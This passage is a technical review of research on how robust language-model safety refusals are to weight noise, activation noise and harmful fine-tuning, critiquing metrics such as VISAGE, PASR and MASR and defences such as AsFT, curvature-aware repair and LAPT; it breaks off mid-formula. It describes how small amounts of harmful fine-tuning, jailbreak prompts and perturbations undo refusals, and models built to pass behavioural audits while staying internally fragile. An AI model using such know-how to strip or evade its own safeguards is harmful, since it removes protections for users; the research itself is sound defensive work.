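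*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of a training example's gradient to judge whether the example pushes the model towards harm, which the gradient's length does not indicate. Training on an example with gradient $g_i$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, this changes the loss on an unsafe answer with gradient $g_u$ by $-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_u$. If the dot product is positive, the unsafe answer becomes more likely, even if the training example looks harmless.

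Reddy and colleagues compressed the gradients and calculated them only for the last four layers. This let them process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, an open post-training dataset, in about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% that best matched a set of unsafe answers. Across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak search by up to 22% and largely preserved general ability. The reduction was smaller when a language model chose the examples to remove. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems.

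However, even filtered data can undo most of a model's refusals when training is harsh. Guo and colleagues, whose training was much harsher than that of Bach and colleagues, ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data. Training Llama on the 100 that matched least gave an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. The least conflicting examples under another published ranking method gave 66.7%.

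## Random noise in the weights and the safety basin

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction set by the training data, while random noise has no preferred direction. Peng and colleagues found that refusals survive a surprising amount of random noise in four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Each model has a safety basin around it, a region in which random changes to the weights leave the refusals intact.

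### Measuring the basin

Noise of one fixed size would disturb a layer with small weights far more than a layer with large ones. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues drew a random direction $d$ and stretched the part belonging to each layer $i$ to the length of that layer's own weights:

$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\|,\qquad f(\alpha)=\text{ASR}(\theta+\alpha\hat d).$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the weights in every layer move by a tenth of their norm. $\alpha$ ranged from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ in 20 steps. At each step the model answered the first 80 harmful prompts in AdvBench, and every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted towards the attack success rate (ASR).

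The attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed near $\alpha=0$, then rose almost in a single step further out. Different random directions gave similar curves, and Llama-2-13B had a wider basin than the 7B version. The flat region was unexpected because training on ten harmful examples can undo most refusals, so small weight changes in any direction might well have made the model unsafe.

To summarize a curve in one number, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation):

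$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100-f(\alpha)\big],\quad\text{subject to } f(\alpha)<100.$$

They averaged it over three random directions. Higher scores mean safer surroundings.

| Model | VISAGE | ASR without noise, 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.40 | 0.38% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.19% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 2.5% |

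Llama-3 has no default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), so its score comes from a test with Llama-2's system prompt. In one place the paper gives a different score for Vicuna, 73.26, but this does not affect the ranking.

Read literally, the condition $f(\alpha)<100$ excludes every point where the model no longer refuses anything. Suppose a model has an ASR of 0% out to $\alpha=\pm0.1$ and 100% everywhere else. Only the safe points count, so the model gets a perfect 100, as would one with a basin four times as wide. If the ASR outside the basin were 99%, those points would count too, and the score would drop to $0.2\times100+0.8\times1=20.8$. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work.

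### Fine-tuning, system prompts and jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Vicuna on the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, then tested the models on all 520 AdvBench prompts.

| Model | Before | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful + 100 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 1.2% |

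The mixture of harmful and safe examples kept both models safe, whereas a similar mixture only partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

Peng and colleagues also plotted the weights after each pass through the data. The plot's axes ran from the original model to the two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path that training takes and would barely show it. The path left the basin when the model was trained on harmful data alone, but stayed inside when it was trained on the mixture. They conclude that fine-tuning breaks safety by moving the model out of its basin. This is accurate, but it gives little information about how far away the basin's edge is. The model trained on harmful data alone was unsafe, so the line leading to it had to cross an edge somewhere, and that edge may be much closer than the edge in random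 directions.

The system prompt can change the safety basin even when the weights stay the same. The table gives VISAGE scores for four kinds of system prompt. The role-play prompt is an instruction to obey the user absolutely.

| Model | None | Default | Llama-2's | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 80.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | none exists | 90.4 | 78.4 |
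| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 20.8 | 74.1 | 85.7 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 56.1 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.6 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the score of every model that had one, by 53 points for the older Mistral. The paper also says that Llama-2's prompt improves safety in all models, but in its own results the prompt lowered the newer Mistral's score by 8 points and Vicuna-7B-v1.3's by 2. For Vicuna without a system prompt, the original weights were a local peak in ASR, so some slightly noisy copies refused more often than the released model.

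Noise can also make jailbreaks less effective. Peng and colleagues ran adversarial prompts that other researchers had optimized against Llama-2 and Vicuna on noisy copies of both models. Some of these copies had a far lower attack success rate (ASR) than the original model. The Llama-2 result comes from only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model, so each prompt accounts for nearly 17 percentage points of the ASR.

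The linear model of refusal from the opening section shows why noise might stop a jailbreak but leave an ordinary refusal intact. In that model, a plain harmful prompt with a margin of 3 got past the refusal only 0.13% of the time. Under the same noise, an optimized prompt that has pushed the score just below zero, to $-0.1$, fails 46% of the time, because any increase of more than 0.1 restores the refusal. Adding noise to the weights before each answer would therefore be a simple defence. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by optimizing a prompt against several noisy copies of the model at once.

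### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues extended the idea to other abilities and directions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench). They gave every perturbation the same length as Gaussian noise and varied only the direction.

Along random directions, all four abilities had basins: regions where scores stayed nearly constant, and outside which they collapsed. The safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral. The programming basin was comparatively narrow in Llama and Qwen. Qwen's smallest model, with half a billion weights, had a smooth curve instead of a basin, which fits the finding that larger models tolerate more noise.

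Along the worst direction that Chen and colleagues could find, the loss for every ability in every model had already reached its maximum at the smallest perturbation plotted.

For fine-tuning directions, they took the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights and stretched or shrank it to the same standard length. They did this for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

- Qwen's official long-context version, whose developers had trained it on data similar to the original. The curve looked much like the one for random noise.
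- A version trained once through Alpaca, the general instruction dataset. The basin was narrower and its sides steeper.
- A version trained for ten steps on harmful examples from AdvBench. Safety collapsed quickly, but mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up about as well as under random noise.

Chen and colleagues' curves show that moving along the true worst-case direction destroyed both refusals and the model's other abilities. Harmful fine-tuning was close to the worst case for refusals but close to a random direction for everything else, so their description of it as moving along nearly the worst-case direction is too broad. Losing mainly refusals is more dangerous than general collapse because the model stays capable.

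### Why a basin and a cliff can coexist

In the linear example, random noise had to be about $\sqrt d$ times longer than the most damaging shift to do the same harm. For a model with 7 billion weights, $\sqrt d\approx 84{,}000$.

Suppose that a refusal fails once the weights move a distance of 1 in some damaging direction $w$. Noise with standard deviation 0.01 per weight has a total length of about $0.01\times84{,}000=840$, but its component along $w$ is typically only 0.01, a hundredth of the distance needed to break the refusal. A worst-case change of the same length lies entirely along $w$ and moves the weights 840 times as far as needed. The model can therefore be very robust to random noise and still have no defence against worst-case changes.

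The example also shows a weakness in comparing changes of equal length. If the shortest damaging change is hundreds of times shorter than the noise, a plot on the scale of the noise can only show total failure. The worst-case curves of Chen and colleagues show that safety drops sharply, but not how small a change is enough to cause the drop. That size matters most in practice because fine-tuning often moves weights only a short distance. Stretching a short fine-tuning step to the length of the noise has a similar drawback, since most of the resulting curve describes models that no training run would produce.

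Random noise eventually causes harm because its small effects in billions of directions add up. The total depends mainly on the model's average curvature, not the particular noise, which would explain why different random directions give nearly identical curves. It does not explain why the safety basin's edge is so abrupt. The noise may break mechanisms that all prompts share, causing many refusals to fail together.

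### Do other abilities fail with safety?

The two papers seem to disagree about whether weight noise can produce a competent model without refusals or mostly produces a broken one. Peng and colleagues say that capability declines gradually and that the model still writes fluently where the attack success rate is high. Chen and colleagues say that models lose all their capabilities outside the basin.

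Much of the difference could come from how they measured.

| | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A fraction of each layer's length | Equal standard deviation for every weight |
| Capability tested on | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-8B-2410 |
| Tests | Three MMLU subjects | MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval |
| Curves | Raw accuracy | Rescaled so that each runs from 0 to 1 |

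If typical weights have size 0.02 in one layer and 0.1 in another, noise with standard deviation 0.01 changes the first layer by 50% and the second by 10%. Noise of the same size in every layer could therefore break the whole model by badly damaging a few sensitive layers, even while the rest were almost intact. Scaling the noise to each layer's weights would change both layers by the same fraction.

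The tests also differ. Chen and colleagues found basins only when the model had to generate an answer, which was then marked right or wrong. When they scored models by the probability assigned to the correct answer, the curves were smooth. Researchers commonly score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, and if Peng and colleagues did the same, they should have seen a gradual decline even in a model with a sharp basin. Rescaling exaggerates the contrast. Guessing gives 25% on a four-choice test, so a fall from 70% to 25% and one from 30% to 25% would both appear as a complete loss. One of the three subjects in the other paper was abstract algebra, a test of only 100 questions on which Llama-2 scored little better than guessing to begin with. Its accuracy had a second peak at $\alpha=0.2$, which is probably due to chance.

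The fluency claim is based on perplexity, which stayed low for Llama-2 until $|\alpha|$ exceeded 0.4, and on sample answers along one random direction. At $\alpha=-0.25$, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem and complied with a request for a tutorial on creating viruses. The visible part of that tutorial was fluent, but it gave only vague advice about the needs of the person being helped, which would not help anyone create a virus. At $\alpha=+0.25$, the model refused the harmful request and failed the arithmetic problem. At $\alpha=\pm0.5$, the ends of the range, it produced gibberish.

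Gibberish contains no refusal phrase, so keyword detection counts it as a successful attack. The ASR at the far ends of the curve therefore reflects the output of a broken model. Keyword detection can also count refusals where there are none. Llama-2's base model, which has no safety training, scored below 100% with the chat format because it sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the detector counted the repeated words as a refusal. Peng and colleagues checked their result with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, on two sets of prompts and again found basins, so the basin is unlikely to be only a product of keyword matching. But a classifier can also flag an answer because its tone is compliant, and neither method measures whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

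The two accounts are compatible if small amounts of noise leave refusals intact, large amounts stop the model from working at all, and, in some models, intermediate amounts leave it fluent but no longer refusing. The curves of Chen and colleagues suggest that this intermediate range is at most narrow in Llama and Qwen, whose safety and general-knowledge basins are equally wide, and could be wider in Mistral. Measuring the width of this range, which is what matters for safety, would require counting usable harmful answers and testing ordinary ability at every noise level, on the same model and with the same noise.

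### The narrow safety basin

Random directions are almost never the ones in which training moves a model's weights. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead studied the alignment direction, the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and those of its base model. They compared how far the weights could move before the model stopped behaving safely, both along this direction and along one obtained by harmful fine-tuning.

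| Model | Tolerance along alignment direction | Along harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the result a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in the other. AsFT (anchoring safety in fine-tuning) is a method meant to keep training inside it. It splits each change $\Delta W$ into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and penalizes the second:

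$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|C^{\perp}\Delta W\|^2,$$

where $C^\perp$ removes everything along the alignment direction. In the standard test, they fine-tuned four models on 1,000 news-classification examples, a tenth of which they had replaced with harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning left the models giving unsafe answers to 43.1% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 7.6% for AsFT. Classification accuracy was 88.3% and 87.8%.

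The method evidently works in these tests, but the explanation is less certain. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates have an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and conclude that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular. Yet random directions in 7 billion dimensions should have a similarity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}\approx0.00001$, by a formula that Peng and colleagues also use. The reported 0.0085 is hundreds of times too high for independent directions across the whole model. It may come from smaller pieces of the model, but it is a poor basis for calling the harmful updates unusually close to perpendicular.

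Weight space has so many dimensions that nearly every update is almost perpendicular to any given direction. If the alignment direction is a single vector, AsFT's penalty covers every direction but one and hardly differs from a penalty on all movement of the weights. Yang and colleagues tried penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead. This did not reduce harm, as expected if an ordinary update barely moves along that direction. A better control would penalize the total distance equally in all directions. If that worked as well as AsFT, the benefit would come from moving the weights less, not from keeping them within a safe corridor.

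The alignment direction runs from the base model, which has no safety training, to the chat model. When Peng and colleagues followed this line backwards for Llama-2, the attack success rate was low around the chat model and high at the base model.

### Evidence against a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues, whose projection experiments cast doubt on a self-contained safety module in the weights, also compared whole sets of directions. For each weight update they found the main directions of change and stored them as the columns of a matrix $Q$. They then measured how much two updates share:

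$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. If safety had a subspace of its own, training that adds safety and training that removes it should overlap strongly there, while training on mathematics should stay mostly outside.

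All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the update from harmful training overlapped most with the one from mathematics training, not with the original alignment update. In models that had received only safety tuning, the update from mathematics training was closest to the safety update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions are those in which training changes behaviour most, for better or worse. A defence that restricts movement along them therefore limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

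This weakens the idea that keeping updates aligned with past safety training will make them safe. Ponkshe and colleagues have the stronger evidence on that point, because they compared the alignment directions with random ones under matched conditions, across five models. None of this refutes the tolerances that Yang and colleagues measured, which describe a single direction, not a subspace of many. A model may be more fragile along a harmful update than along the alignment direction even though both kinds of training use many of the same directions.

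### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Another defence repairs the model after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, start from the observation that fine-tuning hardly changes how a model's loss varies across harmful texts. For Llama-2-7B, the losses on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 on examples from Dolly, the dataset used for fine-tuning. They infer that the safety mechanisms are still there. The correlation does not establish this, because training on Dolly naturally changes predictions on Dolly most, and loss on harmful text is a poor measure of refusals, since it stayed almost the same while many refusals disappeared.

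The repair raises the loss on harmful examples while keeping the loss on ordinary ones nearly constant:

$$\Delta\theta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}.$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ points towards a higher loss on harmful examples. $H_{\text{retain}}$ contains the curvatures of the loss on ordinary examples, and dividing by them shortens the step in directions where ordinary performance is sensitive. For example, if two directions raise the harmful loss equally fast, but the ordinary loss has a curvature of 100 in the first and 1 in the second, the formula gives steps of 0.01 and 1. Together these raise the harmful loss by 1.01 and the ordinary loss by $\tfrac12(100\times0.01^2+1\times1^2)=0.505$. A plain gradient step would move 0.505 in both directions to raise the harmful loss by the same amount, and would raise the ordinary loss by 12.9.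 The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Bach and colleagues approximate it and change only the small set of LoRA weights.

The experiments covered three models fine-tuned on Dolly with LoRA. Llama Guard 3 and human reviewers judged the models' responses to 382 AdvBench prompts. SaLoRA, one of the rival methods, protects safety features during fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | SaLoRA | Curvature-aware repair |
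|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repair raised the loss on Dolly by 0.1 to 0.2, so the model lost a little of what it had learned in fine-tuning. The repaired Llama-3.1 also remained vulnerable when Bach and colleagues started its answer with a few compliant words. The ASR was 63.0%, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

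Bach and colleagues then used VISAGE to measure how well the repair withstands noise. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.1 after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 32.1 with SaLoRA and 56.1 with the repair. Without noise, the SaLoRA and repaired models differ in safety by only about two points, which is too little to explain the gap in their scores, so the scores must also reflect safety at nearby weights. The repaired model probably tolerates random noise better. The researchers also treat this as a sign of resilience to further adaptation, but they did not test that by fine-tuning the repaired model again.

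### Does VISAGE predict safety after fine-tuning?

Peng and colleagues say that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning a model in advance. Their evidence is the comparison of Llama-2 and Vicuna, in which the model with the higher score stayed safer, but chance alone would put two models in the right order half the time. The difference was also small, at 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points for 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and Llama-2 was already 2.3 points ahead before fine-tuning. With 520 prompts, the sampling error on such a difference is one to two points, not counting variation between training runs.

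Another comparison, from the experiments with AsFT, is evidence against VISAGE. Llama-3 has a higher VISAGE score than Llama-2 when both use Llama-2's system prompt (90.4 and 85.3), and about the same score when neither has a system prompt (81.1 and 80.7). Yet after ordinary fine-tuning on the same contaminated news data, Yang and colleagues found unsafe answers to 73.6% of harmful prompts for Llama-3 and 17.6% for Llama-2. This does not show that the score is worthless, because they used LoRA and a different judge, and the same learning rate may be harsher for one model than for the other. But VISAGE is meant to measure fine-tuning risk without assumptions about the data, and such a measure should reflect a difference of that size.

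Chen and colleagues offer better evidence that tolerance of noise has some causal effect, because they changed the basin before fine-tuning instead of comparing finished models. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. This widened its basin, and when they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, it lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with the usual optimizer or with two other methods meant to flatten the loss. However, the experiment measured general ability, not refusals, and the model was too small to have much safety behaviour to lose.

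VISAGE is a reasonable measure of how well refusals withstand random weight noise under a given system prompt, but it is still unproven as a predictor of how well they withstand training. There is good reason to doubt that it predicts this, because VISAGE averages over random directions, while fine-tuning follows one of the rare directions in which the basin can be dozens of times narrower. A fair test would apply the same fine-tuning to a dozen models with similar starting ASRs, repeat each run several times, and check whether VISAGE ranks the results better than the starting ASR does.

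## Random shifts in the model's activations

Researchers can also add random noise to a model's activations, one layer at a time, while it writes an answer. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals in 12 open models survive this noise. They report that "minor" shifts can trigger unsafe answers and conclude that even well-aligned models lack local robustness. The models often failed, but the noise was large, and the most striking figures count the worst of many attempts.

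### One layer at a time

Gu and colleagues used the first 100 harmful prompts in AdvBench. They chose a layer, drew a random Gaussian vector, rescaled it and added it to the activation from which the model computes the next token. They repeated this before every new token of the answer. They ran the whole test once for each layer, so a model with 32 layers gave 3,200 noisy answers.

Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each answer was safe. Its instructions counted nonsense as safe, so gibberish should not inflate the attack success rate (ASR) as it can when researchers only search for refusal phrases. Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if prompt $i$ gets an unsafe answer with noise at layer $l$, and 0 otherwise. The paper has two main summary measures:

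$$\text{PASR}=\max_l \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N A_i^{(l)},\qquad \text{MASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_l A_i^{(l)}.$$

PASR, the peak-layer attack success rate, is the failure rate at the worst layer. MASR, the max-layer attack success rate, is the share of prompts that fail with noise in at least one layer. If noise in one layer causes a failure only on the first of two prompts, and noise in another causes a failure only on the second, PASR is 50% and MASR is 100%.

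| Safety-trained model | Layers | ASR without noise | PASR | MASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 11% | 33% | 77% |

Four reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 had MASRs between 93% and 100%, but even without noise, three of them gave unsafe answers to more than 40% of the prompts.

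### The size of a "minor" shift

The rescaling gives the noise $\delta$ the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across its coordinates as the activation $h$. The squared length of a vector with $d$ coordinates is $d(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, so

$$\|\delta\|^2=d(\mu^2+\sigma^2)=\|h\|^2.$$

The noise is as long as the activation. If the mean is close to zero, the two vectors are almost perpendicular, and an activation of length 100 becomes one of length 141 that points 45 degrees away from the original. When the next layer rescales its input to a standard length, the original signal keeps only 71% of its strength and is mixed with equally strong noise, a change that is hard to call minor. Liu and colleagues compared activation noise with weight noise and quantization, and one of their settings was 0.08 standard deviations, less than a tenth as much noise per coordinate.

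A model can probably still write sentences under so much noise because the noise leaves most of the prompt's activations unchanged. Attention in later layers can retrieve the request from those positions.

Gu and colleagues rescaled the noise to keep the model from collapsing, and checked this by measuring the perplexity of the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 4.0 without noise to 7.8 with rescaled noise. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 886 without noise, 702 with rescaled noise and 623,489 with noise that had not been rescaled. A perplexity of 886 is implausibly high for ordinary refusals, so a few strange answers may dominate the Llama averages. The researchers did not test general abilities under noise, so it is hard to tell a working model that has stopped refusing from a badly damaged one. Their printed example of a successful case for Llama is a single sentence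 that announces a guide but gives no instructions.

### What the maximum hides

MASR gives every prompt as many chances to fail as the model has layers. If noise in each of 32 layers had an independent 10% chance of producing an unsafe answer, the MASR would be

$$1-0.9^{32}\approx 97\%.$$

If adding noise at each layer had an independent 8% chance of producing an unsafe answer, that would be enough to match the 92% MASR for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 8% is less than half the model's 18% ASR without noise. Real failures are not independent, because some prompts fail at many layers and others at few, and this lowers the MASR. Comparing 92% with 18% is still misleading, because the MASR comes from 32 attempts per prompt and the ASR without noise from one. A fair baseline would sample 32 answers to each prompt without noise and count the prompts with at least one unsafe answer.

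The judge, QwQ-32B, also has 32 chances to make a mistake that affects the result. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 answers, more than GPT-4 (62) or DeepSeek-v3 (69), but its 21% error rate is higher than the noise-free ASR of every model in the table.

PASR is more informative because it is a failure rate at a single layer, although choosing the worst layer from the measured results still biases it upwards. If the true failure rate were 30% at all 32 layers, each rate measured on 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the highest of the 32 would typically be near 40%.

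PASR also depends on the particular noise used. Across three random seeds, the PASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65%, while its MASR stayed between 92% and 98%. The 23-point range in PASR is about as large as the biggest gap between models in the table, though Gu and colleagues describe the variation as not substantial.

The average effect is smaller than either measure suggests. Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases in which noise turned a safe answer into an unsafe one and published them as a benchmark, ASABench. Of these, 854 came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model refused 82 of the 100 prompts without noise and has 32 layers, which gives 2,624 combinations of prompt and layer. By this estimate, noise in an average layer undid about a third of the safe answers. The same calculation gives 8% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and only 2% for Llama-2-13B-Chat, although that model's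 MASR was 52%. The estimates may be slightly low because the researchers filtered the cases a second time, but they are closer than either measure to the average-case robustness defined in the opening section.

### The likelihood of the original refusal

Gu and colleagues also measured sensitivity without a judge. They took the model's original answer to a prompt and calculated its negative log-likelihood, the quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimizes, with and without noise. For a refusal of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 90%, the negative log-likelihood is 2.1. If noise lowers each probability to 50%, it rises to 13.9. This measure doesn't require examples of harmful answers, and because it is continuous, it can show a refusal weakening before the refusal fails. Random noise consistently raised the negative log-likelihood in the four models for which the paper plots results.

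However, the model generated the original answer itself, so almost any disturbance should make that answer less likely. A reworded refusal, a harmful answer and gibberish all raise the measure, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

A model can change the wording of its refusals without complying. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons that influence refusals by comparing a model's activity on each prompt with its activity on a slightly altered copy. They found about 50 neurons, 0.014% of the total, that largely determined how refusals were worded. Switching these off changed the format of 80% of the answers to 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only three, each time with a disclaimer. The original refusals presumably became much less likely, even though the model kept refusing.

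They used a more specific measure of sensitivity, the difference between the average scores of words that begin refusals and words that begin compliant answers:

$$F(x)=\bar z_{\text{refuse}}(x)-\bar z_{\text{comply}}(x).$$

A positive $F$ predicts a refusal. The sign of $F$ correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. $F$ is similar to the refusal margin in the linear example, but it covers only the first token, so it cannot detect an answer that begins with a refusal and then turns harmful.

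Results also differed between model families. Switching off the selected neurons cut $F$ by 61% in a Qwen model but had no effect in a Gemma model, where the normalization after each layer's contribution seems to preserve the refusal. In Llama models, the refusal signal depended less on a small group of neurons. All 12 models that Gu and colleagues tested are Llama or Qwen models or derived from them, so their results may not apply to Gemma.

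The effect of noise also builds up over an answer. MASR and PASR both rose as Gu and colleagues let the models write longer answers, from 20 to 100 tokens. The difference between the next-token probabilities with and without noise grew steadily over the first 20 tokens. Some of that growth is automatic, because once the two answers differ by a word, the model is continuing two different texts.

### Does safety training help under noise?

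Gu and colleagues argue that safety training changes how a model answers without making its internal representations more stable. They point out that base models and their safety-trained versions fail at similar rates under noise. The table compares three pairs, with the base model first in each cell. The last column is the estimated share of safe answers that noise in an average layer turns unsafe, calculated from the ASABench counts as above.

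| Model | ASR without noise | PASR | MASR | Safe answers lost, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% / 12% | 59% / 47% | 96% / 94% | 43% / 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% / 11% | 63% / 43% | 85% / 80% | 29% / 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% / 18% | 66% / 42% | 98% / 92% | 55% / 33% |

The rates are close only on MASR, which is near its ceiling for most of these models. On PASR, the safety-trained models did better by 12 to 24 points, and for Qwen the gap was larger with noise than without. They also lost a smaller share of their safe answers on average across layers. This suggests that training makes refusals somewhat more robust to noise, although it also includes general instruction training, which may explain part of the improvement.

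The evidence from PASR depends heavily on the seed. Over three seeds, the average PASR for Llama-3.1-8B was 60% for the base model and 54% for the safety-trained one. With one seed, the safety-trained model did worse, at 65% compared with 55% for the base model.

Additional safety training may not make a model that already refuses more robust to noise. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models and found that harmful output rates rose by up to 27%. Models with deeper safety fine-tuning were no better protected. This is compatible with the comparison of base and safety-trained models, because the first round of safety training could provide some robustness and later rounds add little.

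Ordinary tests might not reveal that a model is vulnerable to changes in its activations. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) define the "audit gap" as the difference between how safely a model behaves and how robust its safety is to internal changes. They deliberately built models that behaved safely but were vulnerable to changes in their activations. These models show that a large gap is possible, but not that normal safety training produces one.

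### Why direction matters more than length

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) linked refusal in chat models to one direction in their activations. As in the linear example, random noise causes little movement along any one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of length 100 typically shifts the activation along the refusal direction by only about 1.6. If refusals depended on that direction alone and had wide margins, noise equal in length to the activation would seldom break them. The high failure rates suggest that many margins are thin, or that the noise damages the computation that produces the refusal signal.

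*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found different directions for different kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested the effect of a shift's direction in a setting without refusals. They reworded multiple-choice questions and studied the cases where the rewording changed a model's answer from correct to incorrect. For Qwen3-32B, this happened with 193 of 2,394 rewordings. In 72 of these failures, they moved the last token's activation at layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question, which corrected 51.4% of the answers. Random shifts of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random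 shifts perpendicular to the useful direction corrected 1.6%.

The useful direction differed from question to question, since the researchers calculated it from each question's original wording. Correcting an error is also different from causing one, and a random shift is unlikely to correct one. Hu and colleagues did test the opposite change on rewordings that the model had answered correctly. Increasing the difference from the original activation by 50% made 9.6% of those answers fail, but the researchers give no matching figure for random shifts.

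They also tried to predict failures from a linear approximation, much as one would with the margin of a linear refusal score. If $m$ is the model's margin over a wrong answer, $g$ the gradient of that margin with respect to an activation halfway through the network, and $\delta$ the change in that activation, the approximation predicts an error when

$$\frac{-g\cdot\delta}{m}>1.$$

Almost no rewording crossed this threshold, including those that caused errors. The ratio ranked a failed rewording above a successful one 68% of the time, compared with 87% for the original margin alone and 50% for guessing. A prediction that combined the margin with the size of the internal change and its growth between layers 52 and 54 was right 95% of the time. But on a second set of questions, the combination scored 93% and the margin alone scored 96%.

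This experiment did not measure refusals, but its results suggest that a calculation based on the slope at one layer may badly underestimate the danger to them, because later layers can enlarge or redirect a shift. The results also suggest that the undisturbed margin is worth measuring.

### Training with noise

Gu and colleagues propose a defence called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT). It adds the same kind of random noise to layers where a model has failed and trains the model to give its original safe answer anyway. The training lasts only 20 steps. They then average the new weights $\theta_a$ with the old weights $\theta_b$,

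$$\theta=\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b,$$

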